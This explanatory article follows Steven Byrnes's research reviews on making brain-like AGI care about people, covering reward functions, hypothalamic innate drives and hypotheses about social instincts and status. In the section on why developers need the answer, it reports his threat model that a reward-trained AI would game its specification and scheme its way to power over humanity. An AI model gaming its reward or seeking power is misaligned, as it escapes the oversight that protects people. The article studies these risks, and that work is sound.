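# Steven Byrnes's yearly reviews of his brain-like AGI safety research, 2022 to 2026

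## The research problem and the posts that review it

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do everything people and whole societies can do with their minds. Much current safety research deals with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots and agents, which developers train mainly to predict text. Byrnes instead studies "brain-like AGI", his term for a hypothetical future AI whose learning algorithms resemble those of the human brain. He wants to know what would make such an AI care about people. At the end of most years since 2022, he has published a review of his work on this problem and what he plans to try next.

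### Byrnes and his four reviews

Byrnes earned a doctorate in physics at UC Berkeley and worked as a physicist in academia and industry, according to the Foresight Institute's short biography, *Steven Byrnes*. In 2019 he began blogging about AGI safety as a hobby, "in little bits of time squeezed between work and kids", as he wrote when announcing that he would work on it full-time. A one-year grant let him do so in 2021. It came through Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's donor lottery, in which donors pool money and a randomly drawn winner decides where it goes. He planned to immerse himself in the latest thinking about what algorithm the brain runs and apply what he learned to AGI safety. Since August 2022, the Astera Institute, a foundation in California, and the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb have supported his research.

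In late 2021, Byrnes was drafting a technical post when he noticed that it relied on many beliefs and terms that no reader would share. The background section he started grew into a series of fifteen posts, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which took up nearly all his working time until May 2022. He revised the whole series in 2024 and again in January 2026. Between the two revisions, he turned it into a 200-page preprint, partly for people who wanted to cite it but couldn't or wouldn't cite blog posts. Nearly every term in the reviews comes from this series.

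The reviews are blog posts on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety research first appears. GreaterWrong (2022), a mirror of that forum, dates the earliest one to 14 December 2022. Byrnes wrote none for 2023 and a year later said only that he guessed he had skipped it. *My AGI safety research—2024 review, ’25 plans* (2024) is dated 31 December 2024 in Byrnes's list of posts. *My AGI safety research—2025 review, ’26 plans* (2025) followed at the end of the next year, and *My AGI safety research: 2026 review, ’27 plans* (2026) on 4 December 2026. All four open with a saying, which Byrnes tentatively credits to the evangelist D. L. Moody, that we should fear failure less than success at something that doesn't matter. In a footnote to the 2025 review, Byrnes adds that the situation in his field is worse, because practically everyone in it thinks that many of the others are pursuing projects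 that would do harm if they succeeded.

### Reward, and where wants come from

Every review assumes a picture of the brain that Byrnes takes from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number measuring how good or bad the present moment is, called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Programmers write the reward function, which is the code that computes the reward, but the program learns what to pursue.

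Byrnes puts brain-like AGI in a narrower family, actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. "Model-based" means that the system learns a model of the world, which it can use to predict what would follow from a plan before carrying it out. The actor is the part that proposes what to do, or in the brain's case what to think. The critic estimates how much reward lies ahead. In the textbook version the critic learns from its own errors:

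δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here V(now) is the critic's estimate before a step, V(next) is its estimate after the step, r is the reward received, and γ is a number slightly below one that makes distant reward count for less. If δ is positive, things went better than the critic predicted. The critic then raises its estimate for that situation, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat its action. Byrnes thinks the brain runs a variation on this scheme that nobody has invented yet, so the equation resembles the brain's method only in general terms. The programs that learned to play Atari games and Go in the 2010s use related methods. In his 2025 review, Byrnes places the problem of aligning brain-like AGI somewhat closer to those programs than to LLMs.

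To find the brain's reward function, Byrnes sorts the brain's parts by whether they learn from scratch, meaning they start life with random or empty contents and acquire everything useful afterwards. He estimates that more than 90 percent of the brain learns this way, including the cortex, striatum, amygdala, hippocampus and cerebellum, and he calls these parts the Learning Subsystem. The rest, basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which contains specific circuits laid down by the genes. Some of these circuits run reflexes, and others compute reward using rules such as "pain is bad" and "eating when hungry is good", other things equal. Byrnes calls these rules innate drives and treats them together as the brain's reward function.

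Hunger shows how the parts work together. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), the thirteenth post of the *Intro* series, Byrnes describes a population of neurons in the hypothalamus that seems to run a short routine when the body is undernourished. It produces the sensation of hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reduces fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. The routine contains no information about bread, money or bakeries, so a child has to learn about them in the cortex. When the child first eats a roll from a bakery while hungry, the Steering Subsystem issues reward and the critic's estimate rises. Over repeated visits, the estimate also rises at earlier and earlier steps, such as smelling the bread or reaching the street, until just thinking of going there is somewhat motivating. The child now has a learned desire to go to the bakery, which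 developed from an innate drive.

Byrnes extends the account to all human desires. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) he argues that compassion and the love of justice come, directly or indirectly, from small cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem, just as hunger does. One argument is that if the reward function of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, always returned zero, the program would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice. Another is that researchers have found hypothalamic cell groups in rodents for aggression and others for parenting and sociability. A third is that a cortex that only learned to predict its inputs would contain facts about what is, and if Hume was right, no "ought" follows from those.

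The MuZero argument shows that motivation requires some reward, but Byrnes also needs to show that kindness requires a reward of its own. A person might instead learn to be kind because kindness helps them get food. In his post on symbol grounding, he responds by examining one drive he is sure is innate, the wish to feel liked or admired. Small children crave admiration even where nothing else they want depends on it. Byrnes himself would be far more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thinks well of him than that some obscure official does, even if the official could do more for his life goals. The craving also varies a lot between people, and some psychopaths seem almost to lack it. Innate drives such as hunger vary like that, whereas practically everyone learns a useful trick like scratching an itch with a fingernail. These are everyday observations, not experimental results. Someone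 who thinks the wish is learned could answer that the regard of famous people has usually been worth having, and that the habit of seeking it generalises. Still, innateness seems the more natural explanation.

Learning from scratch is more contested, and Byrnes lists people on both sides. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold that evolution built specialised modules into the mind, and he expects them to reject a cortex that starts out blank. He groups the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum with them. He lists Randall O'Reilly, who models the brain in the older connectionist tradition, as agreeing with him, along with many, but not all, of the people who build computational models of the cortex. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay by a researcher who had proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions,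 praises the division into two subsystems as a remarkable synthesis of the literature. The dispute matters to Byrnes because his main research question is as hard as he thinks only if the cortex starts out blank.

### The question about social instincts

That question is how human social instincts work. Byrnes uses "social instincts" to mean the innate reactions and drives that give rise to compassion, friendship, love, spite and the sense of fairness. He writes in the 2024 review that the problem had stumped him since he first became interested in neuroscience in 2019.

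In Byrnes's example, Jun tells me that Xiu thinks I am cute, and I immediately feel something. In Byrnes's account, a circuit in the Steering Subsystem produces the feeling, but the news exists only in the cortex, as a pattern of activity among concepts I have learned over my lifetime, such as Jun, Xiu, cuteness and telling someone something. These concepts have no labels. Byrnes imagines the cortex as holding a zillion entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". The genes that built the circuit contain no reference to Xiu and could not specify in advance which of my neurons would come to represent her. Yet this pattern triggers the circuit and most others don't. Byrnes calls this difficulty the symbol grounding problem.

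He considers two quick answers, that the genome wires those particular neurons to the circuit and that a learning algorithm finds the connection, and accepts neither. The neurons acquired their meanings only after birth, and differently in each person, so the genome can't specify the wiring. A learning algorithm would need a signal that marks, at least in hindsight, when the circuit should have fired, and explaining where that signal comes from is the original puzzle. Regions of the cortex specialise, so one can expect patterns of sound in one place and patterns of vision in another, but this helps only a little. If Jun had told me that Fang thinks I am cute, my reaction might have been completely different, even though both pieces of news consist of the same kinds of data.

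Some social behaviour, such as imprinting in geese, is easier to explain. Goslings become attached to a conspicuous object they see 13 to 16 hours after hatching, normally their mother, and follow it from then on. Byrnes sketches how a brain of the kind he describes could do this. A crude visual detector in the Steering Subsystem, which boots and boxes can also trigger, picks out something roughly mother-like and sends a training signal to a predictor in the Learning Subsystem. The predictor learns what this particular mother looks like. After the imprinting period, training stops permanently, and from then on the predictor's output goes through a fixed connection to innate circuits that reward the gosling for staying close. Byrnes offers the sketch as practice and admits that he has not read enough about imprinting to know whether it is correct.

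The trick works for geese because a simple detector can recognize a mother goose by sight, but Xiu's opinion of me has no look, sound or smell of its own. For years, Byrnes's candidate for the missing signal has been what he calls a transient empathetic simulation, a brief, involuntary echo in one's own brain of what one thinks another person is feeling. He also grants that a critic could argue that if no solution exists, the cortex cannot learn from scratch and the whole picture is wrong.

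Byrnes wants an answer in the form of legible pseudocode, meaning steps like those of a computer program but written for people to read. The steps have to agree with how people behave, everyday experience included, and with what evolution would plausibly have favoured. They also need an explanation of how actual neurons carry them out. The hunger routine comes close to this, and he cites his own post on laughter as another small example. In the series' last post, *Conclusion: Open problems, how to help, AMA* (2022), he expects the circuits to be relatively simple functions from inputs to outputs, so the answers may be short. He thinks our social and moral thinking grows out of these circuits through learning.

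Evidence about neurons is currently the weak part of this standard. Anyone can check a hypothesis against everyday life, or ask whether evolution would have favoured it, without a lab. But the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of tiny cell groups with different roles, and Byrnes notes in the 2024 review that most of them remain unmeasured. A proposal about which cells do what can therefore go unrefuted for a long time.

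### Why an AI developer would need the answer

Byrnes wants the pseudocode because of a scenario he has believed in since 2019 and repeats, with minor updates, in the 2026 review. He thinks that human intelligence gets its power from one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, that this algorithm is different from LLMs and more powerful, and that nobody today knows how it works. He expects that someone will eventually reverse-engineer it or reinvent something like it, and that AGI and superintelligence will follow. He admits to being vague about the date. When forced to be specific, he says 5 to 25 years, but adds that it could be more or less.

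Byrnes has a demanding idea of AGI. In the announcement of the revised series, his example is an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and grows it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, with no human intervention. He guesses that LLMs will level off before they can do that. He also gives a reason for his work that doesn't depend on this guess. Since nobody knows yet what form AGI will take, he argues, safety researchers should prepare for several forms, and the brain-like one gets by far the least attention.

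In the scenario, the inventors of brain-like AGI will have a slot in their source code marked "reward function". While their AI is weak, they will fill the slot as researchers in the field always have, trying obvious reward functions until the results look impressive. If the AI exploits a loophole in the reward, which researchers call specification gaming, they will switch it off, try to fix the fault and start again. This process is safe only as long as people can keep the AI under control. After that, safety depends entirely on the AI's own motives, and Byrnes expects these to be callous enough by default for the AI to scheme its way to power over humanity. He expects this because people build such learning systems to find solutions that no programmer thought of, and he sees no principled line between a clever solution that meets the specification and a clever abuse of its wording.

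Byrnes supports interpretability research, which aims to inspect an AI from inside, but he warns against relying on it to catch bad motives. A brain-like AGI would have a world model made of unlabelled entries, like a person's, so engineers would face much the same difficulty that evolution faced. Some entries might be impossible to describe, like the thousands of unspoken habits of a charismatic salesperson. The world model would have millions of entries, and they would keep changing as the AI ran. A company that kept pausing its AI to study it again would lose out to a more careless competitor.

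Byrnes hopes that developers will notice in time that trial and error is about to stop working. If they do, they may search the literature for a reward function and training environment that will work at the new level of capability. He is trying to make sure they find clear explanations and workable ideas there. He says this is one part of the problem and that many unrelated things could still go wrong. In the 2025 review, he doubts that profit-seeking companies will ever feel immediate economic pressure to do the most important kind of alignment research. That is a good reason for someone outside the companies to do it early, but it also makes it less certain that the companies will look for it.

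Since at least 2022 Byrnes has had two outlines of what a solution might be, and in the 2025 review he labels them.

Under **Plan Type 1**, developers would directly give the AI a desire they chose, such as to be subservient, to follow the law or to invent a better solar cell. They would then have to hope that they still liked the AI's desires after it had learned much more and had options nobody had foreseen.

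Under **Plan Type 2**, developers would focus on the reward function. They would find out how human social instincts work and build those instincts, or something inspired by them, into the AI. Byrnes sees humans as an existence proof, since they have these instincts and at least a few people turn out wise and kind.

Byrnes's own account of the instincts complicates the existence proof. In the post on symbol grounding, he writes that they range from kind to cruel, and that envy and schadenfreude are built from much the same parts as concern for others. Developers who followed Plan Type 2 would have to decide which instincts to copy, and they could hardly do that without knowing how each one works.

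## The 2022 review: a question, a method and no answer yet

When Byrnes published his first review in December 2022, he still couldn't explain how human social instincts work. He had finished the introductory series in May but had little time for research in late spring and summer because of a backlog of postponed tasks, two conferences, a family holiday, the move to Astera and a round of COVID that left the family without childcare. He estimates that he spent about 45 percent of the rest of the year on his main project, 45 percent on other research and 10 percent on outreach.

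His other research was a mix of emails, forum comments and side questions. One of the larger projects was a set of notes on what people should do with AGI once it exists, which he published in pieces. One piece, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022), argues that friendly AGIs would in many scenarios fail to stop hostile ones, because attack is easier than defence and people may not trust the friendly AGIs enough to let them act. If he is right, one company could make a friendly AGI and the danger from everyone else's would remain. Byrnes found outreach stressful and not his strength, and mostly limited it to neuroscientists. He planned to divide his time in the same way in 2023.

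### Two arguments for the project

Byrnes calls his first argument the modest one. He hopes that there will some day be a science that can make predictions of this form:

innate drives (X) + life experience (Y) → what the adult is trying to do (Z)

For an AGI, X is the reward function, Y is the training environment and Z is whatever the finished system wants. Nobody can do this calculation today. Humans are an incomplete example, because we can see what adults want and we know a fair amount about how they grew up, but we don't know their innate drives in any detail. In Foresight Institute's *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, Byrnes asks what reward function would combine with life experience to produce a desire for revenge, a sense of fairness or the wish to hang out with the cool kids. He has no good answers, but he expects them to exist and to be far more convoluted than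 anything in the literature.

He warns that predicting Z would remain very hard even with real examples to learn from. Human upbringing also varies enormously between cultures and families, while innate drives vary much less, mostly in strength. A theory fitted to people might therefore predict the effects of a different childhood well but do poorly with a reward function unlike ours, whose effects a developer would most need to know. Still, the alternatives are worse, because although researchers know X and Y exactly for a game-playing program, Z is only winning at Go.

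The bolder argument is that AI designers could borrow ideas from human social instincts, an approach he later labelled Plan Type 2. He opposed copying the instincts whole because he didn't want AGIs with teenage angst, bloodlust or a zero-sum drive for status. Also, by his formula, human drives lead to human goals only in combination with a human life, and an AGI would probably grow up without a human body and with much more power to modify itself.

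Designers could leave out the nasty instincts only if these are separable from the kind ones. In the introductory series, Byrnes originally guessed that jealousy and schadenfreude come from one circuit and compassion for friends from another, with little overlap. But he worried that the sense of fairness might develop from the same innate reactions as jealousy, in which case an AGI without jealousy might not care about fairness either. In January 2026 he revised *Two paths forward*, the post in the series that deals with this. He now describes the circuits for schadenfreude and compassion as separable, so that designers could turn the first down to zero and the second up beyond the human range. But he expects side effects, calls the situation "a bit of a mess", and allows that other kind and cruel instincts may be impossible to separate.

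Editing has another drawback. If an AGI resembled humans in every respect, developers could predict its behaviour by looking at people. They can't do this once they have changed its instincts, or given it an unusual childhood or ten times as many virtual neurons as would fit in a skull. Byrnes sees no obvious link between intelligence and kindness in people, and wouldn't extrapolate one far beyond the human range if he did. Developers would instead need to understand how instincts and experience combine to form moral intuitions. He describes this as a whole textbook that nobody has written yet, and it is more or less the science of X, Y and Z. The bolder argument therefore depends on the same predictive science as the modest one, at least for anyone who wants to know what borrowing from human instincts will produce.

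Upbringing alone isn't enough. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving human families, and Byrnes notes that this has often ended with someone losing a limb. In the 2026 revision he adds that developers control only part of Y. They can design an AGI's childhood, but a brain-like AGI would keep learning after its release, just as grown children who move to a distant city drop habits their parents worked hard to instil. He therefore starts by assuming that the AGI's lasting character would depend on its reward function and the real world, and hardly at all on its childhood. But childhood could matter more, he says, if the AGI did something irreversible while still young or rewrote its own code to lock in the desires it grew up with.

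### Important, tractable, neglected

These arguments are Byrnes's case that the project matters. To justify giving it so much of his time, he adds that it is neglected and tractable.

Neglect is the easier of the two to support. He knew of other people bringing neuroscience to AGI safety, and of one group, AIntelope, that was interested in the same general problem but used very different methods. As far as he could tell, he alone was working on this particular neuroscience puzzle. He was "quite sure" that nobody else in AGI safety cared about the algorithmic role of neuropeptide receptors in the lateral septum, a small region deep in the brain. Small teams were normal in the field at the time. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an overview of who was working on what, lists four to six people for one agenda and about ten for another. A one-person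 project is smaller still, and it ends if that person stops.

In the last post of his series, Byrnes separates the question of how the brain learns from reward from what the brain finds rewarding. An experimenter can study how rats learn with just one thing they like and one they dislike, such as cheese and electric shocks. His impression is that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on how the brain learns and practically none that directly address what is in the reward function. The essay in Asterisk describes a similar imbalance in AI, where researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have done much less to explore which signals should drive learning.

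He argued more briefly that the problem was tractable, because it was a concrete problem about an algorithm, the brain contained a specific solution, and he was "merely" (his quotation marks) trying to find out what it was. He still thought there was a decent chance of hitting roadblocks.

If Byrnes's picture of the brain is right, he is at least looking for something that exists, since people plainly have social instincts. Giving an AGI a hand-picked goal may be impossible, as there is no example of it in nature. But the presence of a solution in the brain is little evidence that anyone can find it by reading. The brain also contains the cortex's learning algorithm, and in his view nobody knows how that works, despite those thousands of papers.

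Hunger is a useful test because Byrnes treats it as a model of what an explanation should look like, and because it involves no puzzle about other minds. According to *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, researchers have characterised the start of the feeding loop, in the hypothalamus, moderately well, but are still very far from understanding the mechanisms of even such basic loops. Social instincts should be harder to explain. Reading the literature also turns up only what someone has measured, and the human hypothalamus is small, deep and hard to study. Byrnes quotes the neuroscientist Cornelius Gross, who said in 2018 that functional MRI can't readily show it and that nobody in the human literature talks about its role in behaviour. The difficulty of studying the hypothalamus is partly why the problem is both neglected and hard to solve.

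The problem seems to have been tractable up to a point. Studies of rodents offered clues about where to look, and the symbol grounding problem rules out many easy answers, so a patient reader could hope to arrive at a few good hypotheses. Finding out which of them is true would be harder, and Byrnes's own plan of work faces the same difficulty.

### The plan of work

When a reader of the introductory series asked how one reverse-engineers a social instinct, Byrnes replied "I don't know!" and offered a loose list: armchair theorising, reading other people's theories, reading existing data and doing new experiments. In the review he turned this into a procedure:

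- (A) Come up with plausible theories of how social instincts might work, in pseudocode.
- (B) Read the literature on the parts of the hypothalamus and brainstem that matter for social behaviour, and on how they connect to the striatum and other regions.
- (C) Try to match the theories to the anatomy, and go round again.
- (D) If more than one theory survives, work out which experiments would decide between them and somehow get someone to do them.

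An exercise from the series illustrates what (A) produces. Many small children are happy to see an adult they know and frightened when a stranger picks them up. Byrnes supposes that a crude detector in the brainstem signals that an adult is present, and that a circuit there responds with fear unless a learned predictor predicts comfort. At the first meeting it predicts nothing in particular, so the child is scared, and the predictor learns to predict fear around this person. If the stranger stays without anything bad happening, and a new toy appears, the brainstem switches to relaxation and corrects the predictor. At the next meeting the predictor predicts play, so the fear circuit isn't activated. Byrnes presents this as practice and doesn't insist that it happens in humans.

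One reader of that post proposed a different explanation that needs no special circuit. Infants learn early that people, unlike rocks, move in ways that simple physics can't predict. An unfamiliar person might do something very good or very bad, so the child expects some of both and feels uneasy. Both explanations fit what parents see. Choosing between them would probably require looking for the fear circuit, which is the kind of work that (D) calls for.

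In the second half of 2022 Byrnes worked almost entirely on (B). He read up on the hypothalamus, reviewed a book about it, and studied the amygdala, the basal forebrain and the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. Towards the end of the year he began to think (A) and (C) were worth more of his time. He had hardly thought about (D). But he had "a looming suspicion" that it would prove intractable, especially if human social instincts differ in important ways from those of rats, because he doubted that anyone could do the necessary experiments on people.

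He argued that the work would be worthwhile even then, because several plausible theories are much better than none. That seems right for the bolder argument. An engineer looking for ideas can try a circuit that the brain doesn't use, although the fact that humans sometimes turn out kind would then be no evidence that it works. His point is weaker for the modest argument, which depends on human beings as known cases of X, Y and Z. A researcher who had three candidates for X and no way to choose between them would not have a known case.

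On the central question, Byrnes wrote, "I still don't know." He did have a better sense of what he was looking for and where to look. He had also corrected some of his foundational ideas after finding mistakes in the neuroscience half of the introductory series. He wrote that none of the mistakes had important consequences for AGI safety, and that pretty much all were in places he had already marked as especially speculative. He was mostly proud to be making progress rather than annoyed at having been wrong, and he invited readers who thought this was the wrong lesson to argue with him.

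He didn't list the mistakes in the review, so readers had to take his word for how little they mattered. A later correction to the post on symbol grounding gives some idea of their scale. The post originally used envy as its main example of a social instinct, but by July 2024 Byrnes suspected that envy isn't one. A child who sees another child's juice box may feel only the frustration of wanting juice and not having it, much as they would if the shop had run out. He replaced the example, and the puzzle it was meant to illustrate remained. He wanted other people to settle whether the larger framework is sound. In the last post of the series he lists the research programme "Is Steve full of crap when he talks about neuroscience?", gives it four stars out of five, and says that if the answer is yes, readers should throw out the whole series. He knew of no careful, well-researched attempt to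 answer it.

### Objections from readers

Readers of the review asked less about the neuroscience than about what would follow if the project succeeded. One wondered whether publishing the results might make AI more socially skilled, or increase the risk of suffering on an enormous scale. Byrnes doesn't expect the results to make AI more socially skilled. High-functioning sociopaths lack normal social instincts, yet they can be better than most people at handling others, just as a mechanic can work an engine without caring about it. He thinks that social instincts mainly affect what an agent wants, and that publishing work on the brain's learning algorithm would speed up AGI far more than publishing work on its reward function. He saw a small chance that the instincts couldn't be properly explained without discussing the learning algorithm, in which case he would probably leave those parts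 unpublished.

On suffering, the reader imagined a developer who installs a published reward function carelessly, thinks nothing more is needed, and creates something like hell. Byrnes replied that he expects developers without his results to try obvious things that give an AGI motives with some "vague distorted relationship" to human values, rather than random goals such as making paperclips. If that is coming anyway, he would rather they had more understanding and control. This is reasonable, but it leaves open whether half-understood social instincts would be a worse distortion than the developers' own inventions. Byrnes offered to email his sketchy notes on the considerations for and against, and granted that reasonable people could weigh them differently.

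Another reader asked how many humans would use superhuman power well. If people behave decently mainly because they fear punishment, their instincts would be little use in an AGI that nobody could punish. Byrnes had no strong opinion. He cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, who had said in 2018 that he would be fairly comfortable handing such power to either of two AI safety researchers he named, expecting them to hand it back later. Byrnes had shown the remark to many people, some of whom found it perfectly obvious, while others replied that absolute power corrupts absolutely. He added that anyone able to build a virtual human could probably build one without envy or a drive for status, which should help somewhat. He didn't address the point about punishment, which is a serious objection to the bolder argument because nearly all our evidence of human kindness comes from people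 whom others could resist or punish.

The same reader then suggested that people feel less compassion for creatures that are less like them. We care about other people, less about apes, still less about the mammals we farm by the billions, and not at all about microbes. An AGI with our instincts might be kind to other AGIs and see us as microbes. Byrnes doubts that compassion depends on similarity. Dogs can be nice to humans and to goats, and he suspects that people like elephants for their cute faces and the way they move. He thinks the brainstem uses crude detectors to pick out things we might care about. The one for faces seems to respond mainly to three dark blobs in an inverted triangle. Designers could replace such a detector with an ordinary image classifier that responds to whatever they choose, and could even make an AGI find cockroaches adorable and kittens gross.

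This addresses who receives compassion better than how much that compassion weighs against other interests, since pigs and calves also have faces and people still eat them. Byrnes himself worried that an AGI might need thousands of slow, expensive conversations with real people before it developed adult social feelings, or that the good feelings might come only with the bad ones. He thought it just as dangerous for an AGI to feel compassion for the wrong things, such as teddy bears or microbes, as to feel none for people.

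## 2023 and 2024: a skipped review, then "a banner year"

At the end of 2022, Byrnes could not explain how any human social instinct works, but by the end of 2024 he had a hypothesis that covered several. He wrote no review for 2023, so this account of the two years draws on his December 2024 review and the posts it lists.

### Two obstacles

In the 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes names two things that had held him up. He suspected that social instincts respond to transient empathetic simulations, the brief echoes of what other people seem to feel, but he didn't have a single worked example of a specific innate reaction, triggered by a specific simulation in a specific context, with results that fit everyday life and evolution. He was also confused about how the brain could do this at all.

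He describes the confusion more fully in *Spatial attention as a “tell” for empathetic simulation?* (2024). Suppose Zoe is yelling at me. For a fraction of a second I may simulate her anger, and my cortex then sends a weak anger signal to the Steering Subsystem. It would send much the same signal if I imagined being angry myself in the future. Only the first case calls for a reaction to Zoe, such as getting angry back, so the Steering Subsystem must somehow distinguish simulating another person from remembering, planning or perceiving. Byrnes noticed this problem within perhaps his first 50 hours of teaching himself neuroscience, but it took him four and a half years to come up with a hypothesis he found even decently plausible.

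### Valence and the first example

In December 2023 Byrnes published most of a five-part series on valence, his name for a brain signal that determines whether a thought stays or goes. *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (2023) gives the example of the thought "I could open the window right now". If its valence is positive, the thought persists and the person may get up and open the window. If it is negative, the brain discards the thought and searches, partly at random, for another one. Byrnes compares this to a bacterium that keeps swimming in one direction or tumbles into a new one.

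Valence differs from pleasure. Someone who feels cold may go upstairs for a sweater without enjoying the climb, because the thought of getting the sweater has positive valence. In reinforcement learning terms, Byrnes sees valence as a mixture of the reward function and the critic. Innate circuits can set it directly, as they set reward, but it also reflects expectations about the future, as the critic's output does. People can also imagine a valence they don't currently have, just as they can imagine a purple tree. This lets them represent how someone else feels when thinking about them.

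The original fourth part, *[Valence series] 4. Valence and Social Status (deprecated)* (2023), applied the idea to status. Roughly, a person has high status if people believe that others feel positive valence when thinking of that person. Byrnes then proposed an innate "status drive", which makes it rewarding for me to believe that other people find thoughts of me positive. He called this his first good example of an instinct built on empathetic simulation, but added, "Or so I hope".

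Readers objected to both the definition and the drive. One pointed out that Barack Obama has high status even among people who dislike him, while a humble, helpful student can be generally likeable without having much status. Another thought that people could learn to seek status because it brings benefits, and that a hard-wired brain had no way to single out the thought of being admired and reward it. This last objection is the symbol grounding problem again, and Byrnes said only that he hoped to answer it soon with a detailed model.

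The same reader claimed to be a counterexample, having never noticed any emotions about status. Byrnes replied that this reader's brain probably converts evidence of status into very little valence. That may well be right, but it means no single person's experience can refute the hypothesis. The case for an innate drive has to rest on broader patterns, such as people seeking status in every culture, which Byrnes believes they do.

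### What the status posts settled

By January 2024 Byrnes had added a note calling the post at best a small piece of the puzzle. He says criticism from a reader, Rafael Harth, persuaded him to more or less start again. He thought he had no hope of finding the neuroscience behind status without understanding how people behave, so he read about status in February and published two posts in March that contain almost no neuroscience.

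*Social status part 1/2* (2024) starts from small conflicts, such as where to eat. If Alice's preferences predict what happens better than Beth's do, Alice is "mostly leading" and Beth is "mostly following". Byrnes models the outcome as a weighted average. Suppose they are ordering food for a meeting. Alice gives pizza 3 points and sushi 4, while Beth gives pizza 5 and sushi 2. As equals, they order pizza:

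pizza: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 4; sushi: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3

If Alice is the boss and her wishes carry 90 percent of the weight, they order sushi:

pizza: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.2; sushi: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8

The model relies on comparing the strength of two people's desires, which Byrnes defends as something everyone does in ordinary speech. He adds that even readers who reject such comparisons can make sense of a change in how much someone leads, as when a bullied boy decides to stand up for himself.

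In *Social status part 2/2* (2024), Byrnes defines status as a tacit shared understanding of how much a person can lead without getting pushback. This handles the Obama objection better than the old definition did, since people who dislike a president may still expect him to lead. Beth may follow Alice out of fear of offending her (dominance) or out of admiration (prestige). Byrnes treats these as two caricatures among many possible reasons. Others include avoiding blame and trusting an expert guide in a dangerous country.

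The useful result for his main project was a hypothesis about which drives are innate. Everyone has a reason to lead, because leading gets them what they want, and they can learn this without a special drive. Byrnes thought innate drives were also involved, but he doubted that genes could build a "drive to lead". He proposed two narrower drives instead. A drive to feel liked or admired would produce prestige-seeking, and a drive to feel feared would produce dominance-seeking.

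He then rewrote part 4 of the series as *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, published in June 2024. Here Beth "likes / admires" Alice if the concept of Alice has positive valence in Beth's mind, in Alice's capacity as a person with beliefs and desires. The term is looser than ordinary admiration, and Byrnes says one could like / admire Genghis Khan while knowing that he was responsible for tens of millions of deaths. If I like Tom and imagine him thinking about me, the drive works roughly like this:

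valence of my thought ≈ k × valence I imagine Tom feels about me

The factor k grows with how much I like Tom. If I imagine that he thinks badly of me, the result is negative and the thought becomes unpleasant. Only the valence I imagine matters, even if I'm quite wrong about what Tom feels. For example, Byrnes's small son begs to tell him about discoveries in the video game Zelda, no matter how often Byrnes says he won't be impressed. Byrnes thinks the boy uses his own excitement to simulate his father's reaction.

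Byrnes also asked whether an AGI should have this drive. He still didn't want an AGI with the full range of human status-seeking, but he thought the wish to be liked was a major reason people follow norms, so it might be useful by itself. He put off forming a strong opinion until he had a more complete list of human social drives.

The rewrite has not held up well either. In May 2025 Byrnes changed his mind about what determines k and withdrew one of his two explanations of why people imitate those they admire. By June 2026 he was telling readers they probably shouldn't bother with the post at all. Most of what he built around his guess of late 2023 lasted two years or less. He is more confident than ever in the guess itself, that something innate makes people want to be liked, though he now attributes this to a broader drive.

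### Leads that failed

Once he had a target, Byrnes spent most of the rest of 2024 on the other obstacle, how the brain recognises an empathetic simulation. His first answer, in April, was spatial attention. He thinks the brainstem tracks the point in nearby space where attention is centred, which can jump to a sudden noise or an itch. This would explain fear of heights if a circuit raised the heart rate whenever the point was far below one's feet. The brainstem could also use the point's location to tell whose feelings a person is attending to, since the point is in their own body when the feelings are their own and in the other person's body when they are someone else's.

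Byrnes added a second signal, a flag that goes up when crude detectors for faces, voices or gait suggest that a person is present. Two thoughts in quick succession would then be enough, one that carries how I feel about Zoe and raises the flag, and another that carries how Zoe seems to feel. A reader suggested looking for this with brain imaging, but Byrnes answered that functional MRI is too slow to separate thoughts a fraction of a second apart, and that faster methods are much worse at locating brain activity.

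In September he dropped the hypothesis without having run any such test. He still believed that the brainstem tracks spatial attention, but he no longer believed that it uses this to detect empathetic simulations. He also had another theory he liked much better. He credits the change partly to *Intuitive Self-Models*, which grew out of one of his leads. He published its eight posts between September and November.

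The series starts from the idea that the cortex learns to predict its inputs. Some of those inputs come from the brain itself, so the cortex also builds models of its own workings, including the sense of a self that makes decisions. Byrnes uses this to explain trance, multiple personalities, enlightenment and hearing voices. People outside AI safety also read the series. The blog Astral Codex Ten discussed it in *Practically-A-Book Review*, whose author found Byrnes's perspective enlightening.

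In the final post, *[Intuitive self-models] 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (2024), Byrnes says he doesn't want to overstate the connection to AGI safety. But there was so little direct evidence about the human hypothalamus that unusual states of mind were one of the few other sources available. For instance, he asked whether people who "identify with the universal consciousness" still want admiration. He concluded that they do, and that they want it for their ordinary selves, which he considered a very important clue to how the drive works. Observations like this can rule out a theory, but they depend on self-reports and can't identify the cells involved.

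Byrnes had also hoped to learn about social status by studying trance, because he had noticed that status plays an important part in it. He found that status helped him understand trance, but not the other way round.

### How Byrnes graded the year

On 22 November 2024 Byrnes published *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which proposes a single circuit behind compassion, spite and the drive to feel liked. In his review five weeks later, he wrote, "It was a banner year!" He had been surprised that these instincts might share a mechanism. He said many details were still hazy but called the result great progress on the big picture.

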